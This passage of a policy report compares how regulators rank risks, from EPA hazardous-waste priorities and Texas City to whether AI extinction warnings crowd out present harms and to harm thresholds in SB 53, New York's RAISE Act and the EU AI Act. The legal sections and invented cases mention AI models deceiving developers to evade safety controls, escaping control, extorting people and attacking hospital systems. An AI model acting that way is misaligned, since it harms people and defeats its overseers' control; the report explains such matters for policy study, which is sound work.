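| Consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare, low for health | Low | Low |
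| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | Medium |
| Pesticides | High for three types of risk, or at least medium for all four | Low | Medium |
| Accidental releases of toxic chemicals | High | Low | High |
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |

Morgenstern concludes that the EPA's priorities matched public opinion more closely than they matched the estimated risks. Hazardous waste, the subject of the Love Canal cascade, is the clearest example. Chemical accidents fit less well, because the agency was doing little about them even though the public was very concerned and the staff rated them as high risks. They were also among the most dramatic dangers on the list, and a gas leak at Bhopal in India had killed thousands of people less than three years earlier.

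The study measured only the risks that remained under existing controls. Morgenstern points out that some of them may have been low because the EPA was working hard on them. His example is water pollution from factories and cities, which could have returned if the EPA had cut its program to control it. He doesn't think this explains the result for waste sites, where current risks seemed low even without a long history of large efforts to control them.

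Much of the ranking was expert judgment. For hazardous air pollutants, the staff had fairly good data on about 30 chemicals and had to guess how much harm hundreds or thousands of others might do. They also left out qualities that people reasonably care about, such as whether a risk is voluntary or fairly shared. If the public dislikes a waste dump partly because a company imposed it on a neighborhood, its disagreement with the experts' ranking is not simply an error.

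The staff also didn't ask what it would cost to reduce each risk, so the study alone can't establish neglect. Morgenstern suspected that the EPA should still move money toward the high-risk problems it was doing little about. He assumed that the first steps against a problem usually achieve the most per dollar, and that even research or public education would be a good investment where the agency had barely started. That is plausible for radon in houses, which owners can test for and ventilate away, but less obvious for global warming, where one agency's first steps might accomplish little.

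The GAO, the audit office of Congress, also blamed the mismatch on the dozen or so environmental statutes that governed the EPA. Each had its own standards, which left the agency little freedom to compare risks. The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990), a review of the study by 39 outside experts, called the EPA a "reactive" agency because the public told Congress what worried it, Congress passed a law, and the EPA carried it out. Public alarm could therefore shape the agency's budget long after the news coverage had ended.

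### What it costs to save a year of life

Opponents of costly environmental rules used the 1987 study, which Louisiana State University's law school describes as a "cudgel" in the later fight to require cost-benefit analysis. The best-known numbers in that fight came from Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*. They collected published estimates for 587 ways of saving lives, adjusted them to a common method and calculated the cost of each year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. The median for toxin control was about 147 times the median for medicine.

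One of the expensive measures was a limit on radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus. The NCPA, a free-market think tank, puts its cost at $2.8 million a year and its benefit at no more than one life per decade. That comes to

10 × $2.8 million = $28 million per life,

or, by the NCPA's figure, $5.4 million per year of life. Each death prevented therefore counts as only about five years gained. Cancers tend to kill late in life, and such studies usually give years saved in the future less weight than years saved now.

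In a follow-up covering 185 of the measures, Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated that moving money to the most cost-effective ones could save about 60,000 more American lives a year without extra spending. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman objected that the government had never adopted most of the environmental measures in that analysis. Their objection seriously weakens the figures as evidence of wasteful regulation, because if officials rejected a rule that would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars per life saved, they were setting priorities sensibly.

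Critics also object to discounting, the practice of giving future benefits less weight. At a rate of 5% a year, a year of life saved 20 years from now counts as 0.38 of a year saved today, which multiplies the cost per life-year by about 2.7. Discounting makes cancer prevention look worse than injury prevention, but it can't account for most of a 147-fold gap. More basically, counting life-years leaves out illness that doesn't kill, damage to wildlife and, for lead, children's lost intelligence.

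The estimates show that the cost of safety varied enormously among the options that experts had studied. They are weaker evidence of a preference for preventing dramatic events. Preventing injuries from sudden accidents cost much less than controlling toxins, which rarely cause sudden disasters but which many people dread. If psychology explains this gap, dread is a more likely cause than a bias toward dramatic events.

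### How regulators came to act on lead and fine particles

Regulators have also acted against slow, diffuse harms that no single disaster brought to light. Oil companies began adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s, and millions of children breathed or swallowed small amounts, but no one could identify most of the victims. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead content gradually. New cars soon had catalytic converters, which cut other pollution but would have been ruined by lead, so their drivers needed unleaded fuel anyway.

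A national health survey then made the harm visible, even in people who had never complained of any. It tested Americans' blood between 1976 and 1980, and researchers found that average lead levels fell by 37% while refiners were using less lead in gasoline. In 1985 the EPA calculated that the benefits of a much stricter limit would be several times its costs, and it cut the permitted amount from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1 by the start of 1986.

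The harm from fine-particle pollution was even harder to see, because the particles mostly hasten deaths from common heart and lung diseases. In the Six Cities study, published in 1993, Harvard researchers followed more than 8,000 American adults for 14 to 16 years. The death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after adjustment for smoking and other differences. A 1995 study of about half a million people supported the link. The EPA set its first standard for fine particles in 1997, despite strong opposition from industry.

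The Clean Air Act played a large part in this. It requires the EPA to review its main air standards every five years and to set them at a level that protects public health, so officials didn't have to wait for a public outcry. When the EPA fell behind on its review of particles, the American Lung Association sued. Although the act was later used against pollution nobody could see, Congress had passed the modern version in 1970 largely because of visible pollution. The EPA Science Advisory Board notes that new environmental laws usually followed effects that were "readily apparent", such as smog in cities or the decline of the bald eagle.

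In *Unfinished Business*, EPA staff listed depletion of the ozone layer among the high risks that received little effort. Seven months after the study, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, which gave people something to picture. The problem was also unusually easy to control. Billions of people may have used the chemicals in sprays, but Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012) point out in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* that only a few companies made them, and that joint action by those companies kept the losses fairly modest.

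These successes are evidence that regulators do not simply ignore slow harms, but they took a long time. Doctors warned about lead in gasoline in the 1920s, half a century before the EPA acted. A list of successes also can't include slow harms that nobody has measured, and even measured ones may not seem urgent. Viscusi and Zeckhauser observe that smoking kills 400,000 Americans each year but does not count as a catastrophe, because the deaths come from a series of separate risks, whereas 400,000 deaths in a natural disaster would be a monumental catastrophe.

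### The tragedy of the uncommons

Some scholars think that the most extreme dangers are the neglected ones. Wiener (2016), a law professor at Duke University, makes this argument about rare global catastrophes in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*. His title plays on the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. Societies can learn from such losses and organize to prevent them, but trial and error doesn't work for a disaster that may happen only once. Wiener attributes the neglect of such disasters to three mechanisms.

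The first is *unavailability*. Sunstein and Zeckhauser's *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* describes how the availability heuristic can lead to excessive precautions after a memorable event and to no precautions without one.

*Mass numbing* means that people may care less about a huge disaster than about a smaller one because the number of victims overwhelms them. In a presentation to the OECD, Wiener (2010, *Risk and Regulatory Policy*) compared this with other ways concern might change as deaths increase. Concern could rise in proportion to deaths, or faster if people regard a catastrophe as worse than the same number of separate deaths. It could also rise more and more slowly, as in the studies of scope insensitivity.

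*Underdeterrence* affects the people who create the danger. A bank that expects a government bailout has less reason to avoid collapse, and a disaster may destroy the very institutions that would have punished those responsible. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a company worth $2 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is at most

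1% × $2 billion = $20 million.

If it considers only its own money, it will spend no more than a hundredth of the expected harm on preventing the disaster.

Wiener adds that preventing a remote disaster brings few short-term rewards. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) applies this to politicians, who are unlikely to face criticism for ignoring an exotic risk that may not cause harm until years after they leave office.

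Wiener illustrates his argument with a graph of concern against probability. For familiar risks that happen often, experts are more concerned than the public. For unusual risks with memorable examples, such as terrorist attacks, the public is more concerned than experts. For extremely unlikely risks with no past example, the public is again less concerned than experts. The graph is a sketch and is not based on survey data.

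If it is right, a memorable precedent matters more to the public than severity. Some middle-severity harms would then get too much attention and others too little, and people would neglect both unprecedented catastrophes and familiar, scattered harms.

The evidence for the last part of the graph is limited. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for advanced AI, reports that behavioral economists widely accept that people buy too little insurance against unlikely disasters. But much of the research behind that view concerns floods and other hazards that have happened many times before. Wiener himself acknowledged in a 2005 book review that people sometimes overstate rare and dreaded risks.

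People can also fear something that has never happened, as many opponents of nuclear power did. NASA quarantined the first astronauts to return from the Moon in case they carried lunar microbes, although nobody had found life there. Expert warnings, films and analogies can apparently sometimes cause such fear without a real example.

Neglecting a particular catastrophe may also be reasonable. Wiener points out that the lower the probability people are willing to consider, the more disasters they can imagine, and no government can prepare for all of them. Precautions can also create new dangers. An attempt to deflect an asteroid, for example, might break it into several pieces still heading for Earth. He therefore wants officials to compare the risks and costs of acting with those of doing nothing.

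Wiener would have the White House office that reviews federal regulations do part of this work by prompting agencies to study extreme risks they are ignoring. Kuran and Sunstein want the same office to help agencies resist panics about minor risks. The two proposals are compatible, but officials would have to distinguish unfounded alarms from warnings about unprecedented risks, and they may have few past events to judge either by.

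### The Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a production unit. The liquid poured out of a vent stack and formed a vapor cloud, which exploded. The blast killed 15 people, injured more than 170 and caused losses of over $1.5 billion. The disaster was of middle severity, at level 3 by deaths and level 4 by financial losses. At the urging of federal investigators, BP appointed an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its American refineries.

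The Baker Panel reported in 2007 that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge its *process safety*, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. Injury rates had been improving, and managers mistook this for a sign that process safety was acceptable. The standard American rate is

injuries × 200,000 / hours worked,

where 200,000 is roughly the number of hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. Suppose a refinery has 2,000 workers who put in 4 million hours a year. If it cuts recorded injuries from 40 to 20, mostly by preventing falls and cuts, its rate drops from 2 to 1. Suppose that poor maintenance meanwhile raises the yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people from 0.1% to 1%. Expected deaths from explosions have risen tenfold, from 0.015 to 0.15 a year, but the injury rate won't show it until the explosion happens.

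At Texas City, frequent minor harms drew attention away from a rarer and much worse one, which is the opposite of a bias toward dramatic risks. Wiener's account explains only part of this. Major explosions were rare enough for managers to overlook, but managers could have imagined one, since an exploding ship had killed nearly 600 people in the town in 1947. The refinery also had warnings. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the disaster, the vent system involved had at least eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004, most of them releases of vapor that could have exploded.

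Managers needed a measure that counted near misses as warning signs more than they needed a more vivid idea of an explosion. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for counting such events separately from personal injuries. It covers leaks that hurt nobody and earlier signs of trouble, such as failures of safety equipment.

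## Whether talk of AI catastrophe crowds out other harms

At Texas City, managers who watched the rate of minor injuries missed the growing risk of an explosion. Some critics think the debate over AI has the opposite problem. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and company executives signed it. Other researchers objected that such warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing.

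### The distraction argument

The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Warnings of extinction draw attention, money and lawmakers' time to extreme risks from AI.
2. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited.
3. At least some of what extreme risks gain comes out of work on AI's present harms.
4. Therefore, the warnings leave society less able to prevent those present harms.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema magazine essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023), gives the clearest account of how talk of AI catastrophe might crowd out other harms. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and academics can study only so many dangers. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, as in an availability cascade, so a whole society can end up focused on one subject. Richards and colleagues add that rules written with a superintelligent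 AI in mind may work badly for other purposes. For example, limits on the open release of AI models could hinder efforts to make AI companies more transparent or to prevent monopolies.

They also claim that giving priority to extinction risk may weaken work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". One reason they give is that work on known harms also helps prevent extinction, since people who have learned to resist manipulation by today's AI would be harder for a superintelligent AI to manipulate. This is only partly convincing, because if a legislature's time is limited, working on deepfakes still leaves less time for rogue AI.

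The third premise is the hardest to establish. Suppose a newspaper prints 1,000 articles a month, and 20 of them are about AI's present harms. After an extinction warning, it makes room for 15 articles about extinction. If the editors cut 15 of the articles on present harms, only 5 remain. If they cut sports and celebrity news, all 20 remain, although their share of the paper's coverage of AI risks falls from 100% to

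20 / 35 ≈ 57%.

Readers who have become curious about AI might want more articles about all of its harms. A fall in the share of articles about present harms therefore doesn't by itself show that those harms are getting less coverage.

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender put more of the blame on AI companies. They list harms that AI already causes or worsens, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They accuse corporate labs of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They make a much stronger case that these harms are real than that regulators have neglected them. They offer little evidence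 of neglect beyond the vague voluntary commitments AI executives made to President Joe Biden in 2023.

Both essays treat extinction as very unlikely or imaginary, and much of their argument depends on this. Someone who thought extinction had a 10% chance within a few decades would hardly consider attention to it a distraction, even if other work suffered. The philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, replies that regulators have to deal with both kinds of risk, and that early decisions about a technology can limit later choices. He accepts that time and money are limited, but thinks this is a reason to study the two together.

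The debate over extinction and present harms also leaves out some middle-severity harms. A future AI failure that kills 200 people at a chemical plant is neither, so people could overlook this kind of accident even if they divided their attention evenly between the two.

### Experiments and opinion polls

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the argument on individual readers. The experiments took place in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times,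 so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about existential risk differed from those of the control group. The adjusted p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of effects tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

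| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
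| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but nine of the ten differences in the table are positive, including all those for AI's capability to cause immediate harm. The exception is the rating of impact in the second study, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance. The larger third study did not repeat this result. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of 0.42 looks unlikely, but a fall of 0.1 could easily have gone undetected.

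These ratings are a weak test of the third premise because participants could give both dangers a 9, whereas a legislator with time for only one bill has to choose between them. The experiments also measured the effect of reading five headlines once, but critics worry about years of coverage. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. The data support this conclusion, which is more careful than the article's title.

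In the third study, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones but about equal in impact. If they took the question literally, the equal impact ratings are strange, because human extinction would be far worse than biased hiring software. This looks like scope insensitivity, and it suggests that the public may underrate the size of catastrophes more than that of present harms.

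Polls also find that people worry about both catastrophe and everyday harms. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. That question is about who causes the harm, so the answers are little help in judging how severe a harm people had in mind. For example, the first option covers a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus that could kill millions.

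Other polls are better tests of a bias toward dramatic risks. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), a Chapman University survey found that Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of cyberterrorism. A simple bias toward dramatic risks would predict the reverse, because a terrorist attack is a typical dramatic risk, while economic disruption is usually slower and affects many people a little at a time. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reports that people's main fear about AI is that it will replace jobs. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier.

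The percentages of Americans who view AI negatively or positively depend on how the question is worded. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a neutral answer when they can. In a Pew survey with a neutral option, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the neutral answer. All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, but a general question like Pew's doesn't show which harms people have in mind.

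Politicians also seem to think voters care about AI's everyday effects. Worries about AI cross party lines, according to the Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Before the November 2026 congressional elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots, as the law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*.

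The public doesn't seem to overlook diffuse harms in general. People notice a higher electricity bill or a lost job, and many have watched a child talk to a chatbot, but they can't easily tell when software has raised their rent. Pollsters also rarely ask about harms that few people have heard of.

### What AI researchers publish

AI safety researchers have mostly studied how to keep increasingly powerful systems reliable and under control, while AI ethics researchers have concentrated on discrimination, privacy and accountability. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found very few papers about catastrophes, whereas one would expect many if warnings of extinction had taken over research.

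Silva and Oduro analyzed 69,290 papers that ten major conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted from 2020 to 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. They chose this method over a keyword search because words like "alignment" have several meanings. "Alignment" can refer to lining up two medical images or to matching an AI system's goals with human values.

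When in doubt, the model kept a paper as ethics or safety, which left 8,374 candidates. In a second stage, a related model removed those in which the ethics or safety concern was only a side note, and gave each of the others a main topic. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. These are some of the safety topics:

| Main topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (how a model works inside) | 761 |
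| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 |
| Alignment training (training a model to behave as intended) | 398 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors) | 113 |
| Agent foundations (theory of how goal-seeking systems behave) | 37 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 |
| Control (limiting the damage from a model that may not cooperate) | 2 |
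| Biorisk | 1 |

Silva and Oduro count the last four topics as research on catastrophic risk. Those topics together account for 28 papers, or 1.3% of the safety papers.

The 1.3% is the share of papers mainly about four narrow topics, so it doesn't measure how much research would help prevent a catastrophe. Each paper has one main topic, and a study that looked inside a model for signs of deception could count as interpretability instead. Many researchers work on interpretability or oversight because they fear a catastrophe. Including scalable oversight and agent foundations would bring the total to 178 papers, or about 8%. Silva and Oduro define the whole safety class as work on making highly capable systems safe from dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, so by that standard all 2,182 papers are relevant.

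The count also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports. AI companies publish many of their tests for dangerous capabilities in industry reports, so the amount of work on catastrophic risk is probably larger than the count suggests. The classification isn't fully reliable either. When a second language model classified a sample of the papers, it agreed with the first 85% of the time on whether a paper's ethics or safety concern was central enough to include the paper. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

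Changes over time are a better test of crowding out. Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. Ethics grew from 318 papers to 1,213 over the same period. As a share of all papers, ethics went from

318 / 6,946 ≈ 4.6% to 1,213 / 20,160 ≈ 6.0%.

Ethics research thus grew slightly faster than the conferences did, even as safety research grew much faster. At the machine learning and language conferences, however, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2% in 2025, which gives the distraction argument some support. Ethics research might also have grown more without competition from safety research, but these figures can't show whether it would have.

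Silva and Oduro think that AI safety has overshadowed ethics. They focus on racism, and found that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and that none named Black communities. They argue that whether the field treats a harm as a catastrophe or as mere bias depends on who suffers it, not on how severe it is. If they are right, making the public debate less dramatic wouldn't fix this kind of neglect. Because their definitions put most research on social bias under ethics, they also checked the wording of 254 papers focused on race, and only 3 described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. This is good evidence that the two fields describe harm differently, but it doesn't establish why.

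The size of the safety field depends heavily on its definition. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition that included general robustness. They collected 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed papers from twelve conferences. When Silva and Oduro compared the two datasets, only 27% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety also counted as safety under the narrower definition.

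Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations took place within either safety or ethics. If the two fields mostly employ different people, growth in one is less likely to take researchers directly from the other, although both may still compete for students and grants. The separation isn't complete, though, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had a record that mixed the two.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) found that most safety research dealt with ordinary engineering problems. They sorted 383 papers, nearly all peer-reviewed, by eight types of risk. The most common type was noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when its data contain errors. The least common was undesirable behavior, which included the few papers directly about existential risk. They conclude that public discussion has come to associate AI safety with extinction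 much more closely than the research does.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search terms probably influenced the ranking. One of the three main terms was "robust", which often describes systems that can cope with noisy data. They also ran their search in November 2023, before most of the growth that Silva and Oduro measured, and left out online forums where many people discuss existential risk.

Research on catastrophe was so rare in these conferences and journals that it can hardly have crowded out much else. But the counts don't show that middle-severity harms got enough attention either. Only 11% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. None of the three studies sorted papers by the size of the harm they might prevent. A method for handling noisy data, for example, might prevent a fatal crash or only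 help a phone sort photos.

### Money, staff and lawmakers' time

The distraction argument matters most for institutions, because they control budgets and write laws. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tested a version in which talk of extinction encourages investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies focus discussion on the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. They asked whether each effect was happening, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

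Swoboda and colleagues think that ChatGPT's success explains both the growing fear of extinction and the rise in generative AI investment, which grew nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, between 2022 and 2023. They also argue that executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing down risks. They point out that in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

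They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data may reduce present harms but do little to prevent extinction. They also rely partly on a few well-chosen examples, as their opponents do. Some people in this debate have interests of their own. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in large AI experiments in 2023. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who wrote the Noema essay with Richards, is a vice president at Google.

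Much of their evidence comes from an analysis of 2023, when warnings of extinction first received wide coverage. Google searches for well-known AI ethics researchers and organizations stayed level or rose during and after the spring of that year. In a statistical model of these searches, more interest in existential risk went with less interest in copyright but more in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other links were too weak to distinguish from zero. The model depends on the assumption that no hidden factor affected both kinds of searches, which is unlikely, since one big news story about AI could easily increase them all.

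Funding for work on present harms didn't collapse either. The Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute both won large grants from major foundations in 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for efforts focused mainly on present harms. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so a change in their priorities might not have shown up by then.

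Policymakers paid attention to both present harms and existential risk in the second half of 2023. Members of Congress introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and elections, and Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. But at the international AI Safety Summit in Britain that November, three of the four roundtables on risk were related to existential risk. The organizers said that other international talks and national governments could deal better with present harms. That division of labor is sensible if those governments do their part, which the organizers couldn't guarantee.

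Some legislators have adopted the distraction argument. Britain's House of Lords called fears of an apocalypse exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords did not rule out a catastrophe, however. If critics persuade lawmakers that such fears are a distraction, lawmakers could in principle give too little attention to extreme risks.

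Most of this evidence is two or three years old, and some of it is out of date. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Later that year Newsom signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, so his 2024 veto no longer shows that California's leaders were avoiding the subject.

Good figures are missing for the years since. A proper comparison would show how much governments, foundations and companies spend on reducing each kind of AI harm, how many people they employ to work on it and how many hours lawmakers give it. It would also separate middle-severity harms from minor ones, which the usual division into present and existential risks does not do.

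Even complete budgets wouldn't show whether talk of catastrophe takes money away from work on other AI harms. Suppose a foundation spent $10 million on AI ethics in 2022, and in 2026 it spends $10 million on ethics and $30 million on extreme risks. Its ethics budget hasn't shrunk, but without the warnings of extinction, the extra $30 million might have gone to AI ethics, to malaria or into the foundation's savings. To find out, researchers would have to ask the people who made the decision.

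## Where AI laws and company policies set their thresholds

Severity thresholds are easier to compare than budgets, and they vary widely. In the European Union, a single death can trigger a legal duty. California and New York call some harms in the middle of the five-level scale "catastrophic," while the largest AI companies have mostly written their safety policies for much bigger disasters.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

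SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a general-purpose AI model, which the law calls a frontier model. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk" and follow it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions:

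- A frontier model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.
- The harm would come from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a human did it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft.

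SB 53's thresholds are low for a catastrophe. Fifty-one deaths would be level 3 on the five-level scale, and a loss of just over $1 billion would be level 4. The scale's catastrophic level starts at about 20,000 times as many deaths or 100 times the loss. An incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed none could be catastrophic under SB 53 but "minor" on the scale.

The other two conditions exclude much more. The White House estimated the rent overcharge at well over $1 billion, but it wasn't a single incident, and setting rents is not on the list of dangerous conduct. The list includes murder but not manslaughter, so an ordinary model error that killed 60 people might not qualify.

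MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a draft of SB 53 that set the threshold at more than 100 victims but counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final law lowered the threshold to more than 50 victims but counts only harm from a single incident. Suppose an AI agent extorted $2,000 from each of a million people over a year, for a total of $2 billion. The state could have called this one scheme under the draft, but under the final law it would have to argue that a million separate threats were a single incident.

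Companies must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, but some have much lower thresholds. A company must report any death or bodily injury caused by loss of control of a frontier model, or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine how it works). Even without any harm, it must report a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, when the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

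The cause of a harm can therefore matter more than its size. Under SB 53, a developer must report a broken wrist if an out-of-control model caused it, but not a loss of control that cost $900 million and injured nobody, unless the model also deceived the developer. From January 2027, a state agency must recommend yearly updates to the law's definitions of the models and companies it covers, but the agency isn't required to review the harm thresholds or the single-incident condition.

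The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident as SB 53. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and required yearly outside audits. The amended act covers somewhat smaller disasters because it lowers the threshold, but it does less to prevent them because it drops the ban and the audits.

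New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours, and its new oversight office can add reporting requirements, which could let it collect data on smaller harms. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time appointment in September. In November the office opened registration for developers, and the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

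### The EU's lower threshold

The EU's AI Act has a much lower line. In the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a "serious incident" is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
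- serious harm to property or the environment

Level 3 starts at one death, so this definition takes in nearly all middle-severity physical harm. Some invented cases show how differently the American and European rules work, assuming that each system is one the rules cover:

| Case | Level | Catastrophic in California and New York? | Serious incident in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model acting alone attacks a hospital's computers, and 60 patients die | 3 | Yes | Yes |
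| The same attack kills 5 patients | 3 | No, but reportable if it counts as a loss of control | Yes |
| A chatbot's bad medical advice kills 500 users over a year | 4 | No | Yes, one death at a time |
| A coding agent wipes a bank's records by mistake, causing $2 billion in losses | 4 | Probably not | Probably |
| Pricing software overcharges a million customers by $400 each | 4 | No | Only if it breaches fundamental-rights obligations |

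The EU's rules also have a category for harms that spread across borders, called "widespread infringement". One form is an unlawful practice by a single operator that harms people's collective interests in at least three member states at the same time. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), the reporting duty covers these infringements as well as serious incidents. Scattered harms can therefore count together, but only if the practice is illegal.

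Much of this is not yet in force. The reporting duty applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety features in machinery. In July 2026 the EU postponed its main rules for these systems. They now take effect on December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

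The postponement covers three sections of the act, and the reporting duty is in none of them, as the amended dates in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* show. The duty has formally applied since August 2, 2026. However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so regulators will probably struggle to enforce the duty before December 2027.

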